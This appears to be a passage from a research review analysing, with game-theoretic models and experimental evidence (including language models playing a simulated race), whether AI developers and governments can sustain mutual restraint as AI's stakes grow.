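Faster safety progress also favours pacing, since a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. When danger rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also lowers the effective hazard, because a race moves away from the threshold more slowly. In the example, the hazard halves to about 0.45, which is still above the new upper cutoff of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the change in the cutoffs matters at least as much as the change in the hazard, provided the hazard does not rise faster and faster with distance.

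However, safety progress cannot always eliminate the racing equilibrium. In the example, the hazard rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance from the threshold. If it rose by less than 4, racing everywhere would remain an equilibrium no matter how close g came to the speed of racing.

### The threat of a future race

Firms can also sustain pacing with a grim trigger, the threat of a permanent race if any firm stops pacing. The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then a firm's best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under this condition, permanent pacing is an equilibrium if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at the present level of capability and at every later one.

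This resembles the earlier requirement that the condition for restraint hold in every round, but the temptation G no longer appears. If a rival sees a breach at once and matches it, the breacher gains no lead, so a growing one-round temptation cannot undermine the agreement. The agreement can still fail if racing becomes better than pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and α is 2 up to some level of capability and 3 beyond it. Racing is better than pacing beyond that level, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium even today. The proof does not settle whether the firms could agree to pace until they reach that level.

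Fudenberg and Koh show that if the discount rate r plus the hazard is below α, two firms in the middle range can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns, with one racing while the other waits. With α at 2 and a hazard of 0.9, the discount rate would have to be below 1.1. Taking turns moves the frontier beyond the threshold, so it is more dangerous than pacing. Repeated play between very patient rivals could therefore sustain this riskier agreement, which both prefer to pacing.

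### Starting too late, or too far ahead

In this model, systems already beyond the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that the danger comes only from developing AI further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, note that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if a risky technology already exists, further development can reduce the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner.

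Two firms that have raced past the threshold must therefore survive a wait before they can pace safely, and they earn no growth while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, waiting is better than continuing to race only if the frontier is within about 0.06 of the threshold, a distance two racing firms cover in 0.12 units of time. If the frontier is farther past the threshold, both firms do better to keep racing, although both would have preferred never to have crossed it.

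A large lead is also an obstacle to mutual restraint. In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm races until it catches up, so the leader has to give up its lead. At a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold will do this only if its lead is less than about 0.29, which means it earns no more than 2.4 times as much as its rival. With a bigger lead, it would rather race forever. An American government that thought its lead was large might refuse a pause on these terms even if it took the danger as seriously as China did.

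### When development is hidden

Companies keep new models to themselves for a while before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay by assuming that a fixed time L passes between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model brings neither profit nor danger, and the rival does not know about it. A firm that starts racing in secret builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival then races too but cannot close the gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

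With a constant hazard of 0.9, breaking away in secret is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once. It is worth 0.395 if L is 0.5 and 0.410 if L is 1, and it approaches 0.417 as L grows without limit. Pacing is worth 0.400. There is therefore a maximum lag, L*, above which pacing breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh give a general formula for it, which in this case becomes

1/2.4 − e^(−2.4L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.4.

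Solving this gives an L* of about 0.61, a figure calculated from the paper's formula but not reported there. This part of the result requires a ceiling on the hazard, so it does not cover the paper's own example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where the hazard rises without limit. At L* the breacher's lead is 0.30, so it earns 36 per cent more than it would if its rival had the same capability.

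The maximum lag shrinks as the prize grows faster, falling from 0.61 to 0.36 if α is 2.2 instead of 2. A higher hazard lengthens it, from 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 to 0.87 at 0.95. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is stable at any lag, because a firm prefers to pace even if its rival would never find out. Patience also matters once development is hidden. At a discount rate of 2 and a hazard of 0.9, the maximum lag is 0.98.

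These lags are hard to convert into months because the result depends on how long a unit of time is. If a unit were a year, L* would be about seven months, but the firms would value next year's profits at only 5 per cent of this year's. If a unit were ten years, the discount rate would be a less extreme 0.3 a year and L* would be six years, but two racing firms would need a decade to multiply their profits by 2.7. The example therefore shows which changes lengthen or shorten the lag that pacing can survive, but not how quickly American or Chinese inspectors would have to work.

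Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest shortening the lag by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Openness would not guarantee restraint, though, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every positive lag.

### From firms to governments

The players in the model are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else, which a government has more reason to do than a company.

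Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, but governments know neither. If one government put the hazard at 0.9 and its rival put it at 0.4, the rival would see a deadlock and race. Even if they agreed on the hazard, they would have to pace themselves against a threshold that neither could locate. A cautious government would stay well below its best estimate of the threshold and give up some growth. It would also have to tell a cheating rival from one with a more optimistic estimate.

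The speed of safety progress is also fixed, so neither firm can change it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so racing takes resources away from safety work. If slowing down released researchers and computing power for that work, an agreement would raise g as well as hold back the frontier. This would lower the cutoffs and make the agreement easier to keep.

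### Why the suicide region gives a different answer

Greater danger does not restrain the states in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, but a higher hazard makes pacing easier in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The two models give the same result if the rival is certain to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with such a rival faces the same danger whether or not it slows down, so the danger does not affect its decision, just as the loss from ruin cancels out in the suicide region. But *Strategic Preemption* assumes the rival will race and lets each side deploy only once, irreversibly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival need not race, and firms can slow down, see what the rival does and speed up again.

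A pause can also give the rival a reason to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh show that if safety advances at more than half the speed of racing and r is above α, every credible equilibrium keeps the chance of disaster by any given date at or below a ceiling. In their proof, a firm that pauses leaves the frontier to its rival. The rival then controls the danger alone and has its own future profits to protect, so it has reason to wait for safety. In the suicide region, by contrast, a state that gets the chance to deploy first takes it.

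Coming second is also less damaging in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm that is 0.3 behind still earns 55 per cent of what it would if it were level with the leader. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the second state gets almost nothing, so a state that waits and guesses wrong about its rival cannot recover later.

Neither model clearly describes states better. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race never has a negative value, because firms can lose only what AI would have earned them. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 14 per cent less than pacing. A state could lose far more than its AI industry, and *Strategic Preemption* allows for this with a separate cost of ruin. Adding such a cost to Fudenberg and Koh's model would make pacing easier, because the two sides can avoid the disaster together. In the suicide region it makes matters worse, because a state expects its rival to take the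 risk anyway. So the effect of a frightening accident on two governments would depend on whether each still believed the other might stop.

The answer could change during a single race. While AI advances in steps that a rival can see and match, the pacing model fits better. If one deployment could settle the contest for good, rivals would have no later round in which to respond, and greater fear of disaster would no longer do much to sustain restraint.

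In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race to AGI once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. They race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. A rival that races at an expected loss may therefore still respond to a credible offer to slow down.

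## Concern with relative gains as AI's strategic value rises

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about their own profits, but governments may also care how much the other side gains. An agreement that makes two countries richer and safer can still look bad to the country that gains less, if it fears how the other might use its advantage. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains.

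### How the concern changes the bargain

The relative-gains weight, r, measures how much a state cares about its gains relative to a rival's. The state values an outcome at its own payoff minus r times its rival's. At r = 0 only its own payoff matters, and at r = 1 only the difference between the two payoffs matters.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual restraint gives both states 3, so each values it at 3 − 3r. Racing alone is still worth 5, because the rival gets nothing, and mutual racing is worth 1 − r. The temptation therefore rises from 2 to 2 + 3r, while the surplus falls from 2 to 2 − 2r. Putting these into the grim-trigger condition gives

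δ ≥ (2 + 3r)/(4 + r).

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4r and racing alone is worth 3. Racing alone becomes the better choice once r exceeds 0.25, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

| r | Temptation (prisoner's dilemma) | Surplus (prisoner's dilemma) | δ needed (prisoner's dilemma) | δ needed (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Any |
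| 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.50 | 0.65 | Any |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At r = 1 the surplus is zero, because mutual restraint and mutual racing both leave the two states level. Neither state has anything to lose by ending the agreement, no matter how patient it is.

Concern with relative gains makes restraint harder to sustain in the stag hunt even when its weight, r, is too small to change the game. At r = 0, a state should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too, and at r = 0.2 it needs to be 92 per cent confident. Babic and Wong count shared commercial gains as part of the reward for mutual restraint, but a state with a high r discounts those gains.

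Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the underlying game was not a prisoner's dilemma. The table supports this at moderate weights. At r = 0.5, the former stag hunt needs a δ of only 0.50, compared with 0.78 for the original prisoner's dilemma. The difference disappears as r approaches 1.

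### Why a state would count its rival's gains

*Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) makes the best-known case for a positive r. Grieco was answering scholars such as Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who thought that states could often cooperate without a world government and that the main obstacle was cheating. He thought they had misunderstood anarchy, because a world with nobody to enforce promises also has nobody to stop one state from destroying another. A state therefore has to worry even about a partner that keeps every promise but grows stronger faster.

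He wrote a state's payoff as V − k(W − V), where V is what it gets, W is what its partner gets, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. This is the same idea on a different scale, with r = k/(1 + k), so a k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5. He expected k to be larger between adversaries than between allies, and larger in security matters than in economic ones. His later book, *Cooperation among Nations*, describes states as "defensive positionalists" and uses the idea to explain how governments responded to the codes on non-tariff trade barriers they had negotiated in the Tokyo Round of trade talks.

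In Grieco's units, a breach gains a state 2 and opens a gap of 5 over its rival, so the temptation is 2 + 5k. The surplus stays at 2 as k rises, because the two sides are level under both mutual restraint and mutual racing. A growing concern with relative gains is therefore another case in which only the temptation grows. With δ = 0.9, a breach forfeits 18, so restraint fails once k passes 3.2, which is an r of about 0.76. If both governments expect k to get that high, restraint can unravel long before it does.

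Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, disagreed about where the concern comes from. The states in his model care only about absolute gains, but the constraints they face vary. If the expected losses from war are low enough to make it a real option, a state that gains more from a deal can later use the gain against its partner, so the partner refuses the deal. If the expected losses are too high, the same partner accepts. An observer would think the partner cared about relative gains in the first case but not in the second, though its preferences were the same in both. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, concludes that theories should explain concern for relative gains, and that simply assuming it mistakes an effect for a cause.

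If Powell is right, a state can lower its rival's r by making its own lead less threatening, which would not work if r reflected a pure taste for being first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) starts from the fear that the United States might use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival, which it calls "trampling". One remedy it discusses is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how American models behave. Such a promise would lower Beijing's r only to the extent that Beijing could verify it.

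Nuclear weapons may already reduce r. James Fearon, in a paper for Perry World House, argues that even a huge lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its systems off from networks. But in Fearon's earlier model, from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms also influence how states settle disputes without fighting. On that view, an AI lead could affect disputes over Taiwan or trade even while both sides' nuclear deterrents remained intact, and r would be smaller than Grieco feared but still above zero.

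### Gains that compound

Matthews (1996), in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes*, argued that relative gains matter most when an advantage today makes it easier to win the next one. A rival's one-time gain is tolerable, but a gain that improves its position in every later round is much less so.

Suppose a breach opens a gap of 5, and each unit of the gap is worth 0.1 to the leader in every later round that it lasts. With δ = 0.9, a gap that lasts for one round adds 0.45 to the temptation of 2, and a permanent gap of constant size adds 4.5. A gap that grows by 5 per cent a round adds 8.2, and one that grows by 10 per cent adds 45. A state that breaches still forfeits 18 in future cooperation, so restraint survives in every case except the last. It fails once the gap grows by more than about 8 per cent a round. The breacher's lead then compounds, but this is not the lasting advantage discussed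 earlier, because its rival can still race and punish it.

AI could plausibly show this kind of growth, because better systems may help build their successors. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, say that such a contest has "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their illustration, an AI 5 per cent better than the rival's might capture an extra 5 per cent of world output, and one 10 per cent better might capture an extra 20 per cent.

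They conclude that two countries that are nearly level have little reason to race, because they are on the flattest part of the curve, where a step ahead is worth least and the other can match it. But this assumes that each country sees the other's steps in time to respond. A state that could take several steps in secret would be past the flat part before its rival could react. Momentum also works against an agreement when one side is already ahead, because the leader has the most to gain from going further.

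### More than two powers

Snidal also shows that relative gains matter less as the number of competitors rises. Suppose a state with r = 1 divides its concern equally among its rivals. With one rival, it will never cooperate. With two, it puts a weight of 0.5 on each, and with four, 0.25. If it makes a deal with one rival that leaves the others unaffected, the δ it needs to cooperate falls from 1 with one rival to 0.78 with two and 0.65 with four. The deal helps its partner, but it also improves both states' position relative to the others.

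Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, used a similar argument to predict that fear of relative gains would not hinder trade after the Cold War. With several powers and shifting alliances, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting back economic cooperation.

AI restraint fits this reasoning badly in two ways. If only the United States and China can build the most advanced systems, they are in Snidal's worst case. If there are more contenders, a bargain between two of them does affect the others, because a third power that keeps racing catches up with both. The partners then worry less about each other but more about whoever stays outside. In the example with two rivals, the bargain is worth 1 a round to each partner (the surplus of 2, less half of the other partner's 2). That value falls to zero if a third power gains 2 a round from their restraint.

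### Whether the concern will grow with AI

Grieco's conditions suggest that r will rise. As AI takes on more military work, an issue that looked economic becomes a security issue, and the states involved are already adversaries. Concern about relative gains already seems to affect cooperation. According to an article published by China-US Focus, the US and Chinese governments agree about several dangers, including loss of control over military AI, but judge any cooperative proposal first by whether it helps the other side.

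Shared danger has the opposite effect, though its strength depends on which losses r covers. In the stag hunt from the model by Abraham and colleagues, with a prize of 10, a second place worth 2 and a shared danger of 2, a country that races alone does 0.4 worse than under mutual restraint, but its rival does 3.6 worse. If the racer counts all of the rival's loss in its own favour, any r above 0.11 makes racing attractive. However, 2 of the 3.6 is the rival's share of a common disaster. A government that fears being overpowered has no reason to count that part in its favour, since its own country suffers the same disaster. If it leaves the 2 out, the game stays a stag hunt up to r = 0.25.

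In the earlier example, where the danger stays at 20 per cent of the prize, the game remains a stag hunt at any size if states care only about their own payoffs. But as the prize grows, a smaller concern with relative gains is enough to turn it into a prisoner's dilemma. Again leaving out the rival's share of the disaster, the required weight on relative gains falls to 0.11 at a prize of 20 and 0.01 at a prize of 200. If the danger instead doubled to 4 while the prize stayed at 10, no weight up to 1 would be enough.

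According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, the United States and China both want humanity to survive superintelligence, but their interests diverge on everything short of that, where relative gains and the distribution of power are at issue. This suggests that concern about relative gains would hinder a ban on the most dangerous systems less than a general slowdown. Some forms of restraint may avoid the problem altogether, because a state that would hold back anyway does not need to consider what its rival gains. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents each affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already wanted the policy for its own reasons.

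The United States and China may also be pursuing different goals. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that they are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. If so, it would be harder to tell who was ahead, and being ahead might matter less. A Chinese expert quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reported some interest in artificial general intelligence in China but said that it was not driving Communist Party policy. This is one person's account, and the Party's priorities could change as soon as American systems began to look threatening.

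### Dividing restraint between unequal states

The analysis so far applies to two sides that start level. If one is ahead, the agreement also has to settle how much of its lead that side keeps. Miller, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, points out that when states divide something, a larger share for one is always a smaller share for the other. Both states can benefit from restraint, but setting the ratio between their caps is a division of this kind, and even states with a low r will contest it.

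Equal caps favour the leader, though they sound fair, because the gap stays as it is if both states stop advancing today. Requiring equal capability favours the trailing state, because the leader must wait for it to catch up or help it do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm already refuses such terms if its lead is too large. When states care about relative gains, both proposals can fail because each favours one side.

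Suppose the leader expects an open race to preserve its lead, with payoffs of 2 for itself and 0 for its rival, while the trailing state expects to catch up, with payoffs of 1 for each. Both have r = 0.5.

| Agreement | Leader's payoff | Trailing state's payoff | Leader's gain over racing | Trailing state's gain over racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | 4 | 2 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Halfway terms | 3.5 | 2.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
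| Equal capability | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The last two columns show each state's payoff minus half of its rival's. At r = 0, all three agreements would beat racing for both sides. At r = 0.5, only an agreement close to the halfway terms does, and above r = 0.6 no division of the 6 satisfies both. If AI's strategic value raises r, a settlement available this year may not be available in five years, even if the total gain from restraint has not changed.

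Much of the trouble in the example arises because the two sides forecast the gap differently. If both expected it to last, both would accept equal caps, and if both expected it to close, both would accept equal capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a state's incentives when it signs may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state. Better shared evidence about that gap could therefore help as much as goodwill. Patience might not help, since the longer an agreement is meant to last, the more each side gains by holding out for a better ratio.

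Published proposals differ in how they treat the leading state's advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt progress in AI capabilities, which would freeze any lead, but it would give the trailing state an equal voice by making the United States and China the initial members of the governing council. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the two countries pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Neither country has reached that level, so the trailing state could catch up and the leader would gradually give up its lead. The game in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that cooperation preserves each country's share of strategic control, so it leaves out how cooperation might change those shares, which two unequal states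 would argue about.

That paper also finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a state advancing in secret must gain a long enough lead before that lead becomes decisive. When an agreement freezes an existing gap, the leader already has part of the lead it needs. If a twelve-month lead would be decisive and one state is already five months ahead, it needs to gain only seven more months, while its rival would have to gain seventeen. The trailing state then has good reason to demand stricter inspections of the leader than it accepts for itself.

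Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as equal. If two countries accept the same limit on computing power per training run, the one with better methods will still get more capable models. If they accept the same limit on total computing power, the one with more chips has to give up more. Compliance may also be unequal. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that joint AI regulation would put the United States at a disproportionate disadvantage, because China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing its obligations. A reader in Beijing might reply that the United States has used its own power in much the same way. Even if the objection is unfair, it could stop a treaty, because a government that believes it will be the only one to comply regards equal caps as a loss.

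A leader can also keep its lead and offer the other side something in exchange for restraint. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes that the United States give selected Chinese firms tightly controlled access to Mythos, an advanced model made by Anthropic, to test their software for vulnerabilities, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Goldstein and Salib expect a truce to be most attractive when the two countries are level, but by then the leader has nothing left to offer for it. A government can get better terms while it is ahead, although that is when it feels the least need for them.

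## Evidence from experiments, markets and simulated races

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on two governments and their AI programmes, so researchers have paid people to play repeated games, studied prices in markets where firms may be colluding, and asked teams to act out an AI race. This work provides more evidence on whether the prospect of future consequences restrains players at all than on what happens when the stakes rise, because few of the studies changed the stakes during play.

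### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experimenters can simulate an indefinitely repeated game by having a computer decide at random after each round whether play continues. The probability of another round then serves as the discount factor. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* used this method for prisoner's dilemmas and compared them with games of fixed length. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play, in a pattern close to the theory's predictions.

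*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many repeated-game experiments. People cooperated more often when the payoffs and the chance of another round made cooperation a possible equilibrium, but even then a majority did not always cooperate. An earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007), found that cooperation declined with experience where it could not be an equilibrium, but did not always increase where it could.

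The survey's explanation is strategic uncertainty, or doubt about which strategy the other player has chosen. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good bet despite a lot of doubt. Suppose a state in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is choosing between the grim trigger and racing in every round, and thinks its rival is choosing between the same two strategies. If the rival races, the state gets 1 less from the grim trigger than from racing, because it holds back alone in the first round. If the rival also plays the grim trigger, the state gets more from the grim trigger than from racing, and the difference rises with δ.

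| δ | Cost of the grim trigger if the rival races | Gain from it if the rival reciprocates | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 16 | 6% |

At δ = 0.5 restraint is an equilibrium, but a state would choose it only if it were certain that its rival would do the same. The laboratory results suggest that the last column predicts how real players behave better than the equilibrium threshold alone does.

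If states behave similarly, growing stakes would undermine restraint sooner than the grim-trigger test implies. In the example where δ is 0.9 and only the temptation grows, restraint passes the test up to round 5. But suppose the loss from unilateral restraint grows as fast as the temptation. The confidence a state needs that the other side will hold back then rises from 6 per cent in round 0 to 39 per cent in round 4 and 73 per cent in round 5. A wary government might give up a round or two early, even if it does not reason backward from the expected breakdown.

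Laboratory subjects play as individuals for small sums, usually against a stranger. Governments can negotiate, sign treaties and inspect each other, which should reduce strategic uncertainty, but they also have far more to lose if they trust the wrong rival.

### Stakes that change between rounds

In *Building Rational Cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. They kept the total stakes constant but varied how much was at stake in each round. Pairs did better when the first round had the smaller stakes.

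The unravelling argument implies that purely selfish players should race in both rounds however the stakes are divided. The result makes more sense if many people are willing to cooperate as long as their partner does. A small first round lets them learn what sort of partner they have at little risk, and a larger second round gives them more to lose if cooperation breaks down. Jervis's advice to break one large transaction into a series of small ones relies on the same idea.

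This is encouraging for an agreement that begins while AI is worth relatively little. However, the experiment scaled the whole payoff table up or down, so the temptation to defect and the surplus from cooperation changed together, a case in which theory already favours cooperation. The experiment does not show what people do when only the temptation grows, and a single increase is weak evidence about the effect of a decade of increases.

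### Petrol prices

A related prediction is that collusion is stronger when firms expect demand to rise. Borenstein and Shepard (1996) tested this in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, using retail margins on petrol in American cities. Petrol sales follow the seasons, so sellers can predict next month's demand fairly well. For a given level of current demand, margins were higher when sellers could expect demand to rise the next month. They were lower when sellers could expect wholesale prices to rise, which would reduce the future profits that a price war puts at risk.

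These patterns fit Haltiwanger and Harrington's model. The price wars in booms that Rotemberg and Saloner cited seem to conflict with it, unless firms expected those booms to end. But low prices in a boom can have other causes, such as new competitors, and one cannot tell from prices alone whether firms were colluding.

The petrol study supports the claim that expectations about the future affect cooperation now. It is weaker evidence about growing stakes, because the summer rise in demand lasts only a few months and increases both the gain from undercutting and the profits from collusion. Petrol stations can also see a rival's price on a roadside sign, while a government may need months to discover a secret training run.

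### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

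In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, because both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. The surplus from mutual restraint is −1 per player, so a threat to stop being safe would not deter the other player if only the round payoffs mattered.

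At the end of the race, the winner, or both players after a tie, could lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. These are the expected earnings, over a race of average length (nine rounds), of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Points earned by one player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
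|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always safe, rival always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

Real participants could change their minds, which makes restraint harder. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who was unsafe only in the first round would expect 99.4 points instead of 59. If the rival replied with one unsafe round, the race would be level again and the first player would expect only 54 points. Retaliation deters here because the rival can catch up, which would not be possible if the first unsafe round gave a lasting advantage.

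The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but participants did not. This is surprising because the incentives are very different. A player limited to the two fixed strategies in the table should play safe at 60 per cent only if it is at least 68 per cent confident that its rival will too, while at 90 per cent it needs to be only 3 per cent confident. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

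The higher rate of unsafe play at 10 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added that group after seeing how the other groups behaved. About 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group at 60 per cent. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant.

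The paper's title refers to an exploratory finding that, in pairs where both participants had just played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe. This association was barely significant in one of the two full models and not significant in the other. Participants who had just played unsafe showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to do so again if they were ahead. The data are therefore too weak to support the general claim that falling behind drives unsafe development, and the researchers warn against treating these associations as causal.

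The rival's last move seems to have a stronger effect. In the main analysis, a participant who had just played safe had about 1.9 times the odds of turning unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. This fits the tit-for-tat behaviour common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But the odds ratio falls to about 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in a model that allows for each pair's general tendency towards unsafe play. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe from the start.

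Neither the prize nor the round payoffs grew, so the experiment did not test growing stakes. The danger also fell only on the winner, so a participant who was behind risked nothing by being unsafe unless they caught up. A coup might also endanger only the winner, but an uncontrolled AI would threaten both countries. The most useful lesson for governments is that a large rise in danger may change behaviour very little, though people risking a couple of pounds may not think as hard about danger as a national security council would.

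### Language models in the same race

Researchers could test growing stakes much more cheaply if AI models behaved like human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared 60 runs of each with the human data. Over the first five rounds, humans acted unsafely 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 per cent for Google's three Gemini models.

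GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but people's choices depended mostly on what the rival had just done, while no single factor strongly influenced the model's choices. Some models also reacted to danger far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in 54 per cent of rounds when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always unsafe to almost never unsafe as the risk rose.

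The models' choices also depended heavily on instructions that did not change the rules of the game. Telling a model that the head of its company was a risk-taker rather than a cautious person raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not one of the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do better, but the result is a reason to check that a model understands the game before interpreting its choices as strategy.

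The payoffs in this study were fixed too. Pham and colleagues mention separate work in which researchers varied the size of the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma between language models. Cooperation changed with payoff size, but sometimes in the opposite direction from the theoretical benchmark. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human subjects in a test of growing stakes, at least for now.

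### Acting out the race

The stakes grow in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and technology companies from both countries. Each turn, the teams choose policies and decide how to spend their research capacity, sometimes in secret. Their research gradually unlocks more powerful systems, ending with AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

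Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity defected. When the United States and China negotiated near the end of a game, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

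These outcomes resemble the models in which one side could win a lasting advantage. The games also suggest that patience can be volatile. When a simulated American election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one, the American players often dropped the previous strategy, and other teams could no longer rely on earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute this partly to how players chose to portray the new president.

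The structure of the game could produce much of this behaviour even if rising stakes had no effect. Players know that the session will end, as in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. They also win by meeting set conditions, and being asked about compliance reminds them that they could cheat. To separate these effects, the organisers would have to run games with the same ending, some in which AI became more powerful and some in which it did not.

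The evidence is also informal. It comes from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe outcomes as "common" or "rare" without counting them. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI, and at least 39 included some players who worked on AI or were training to.

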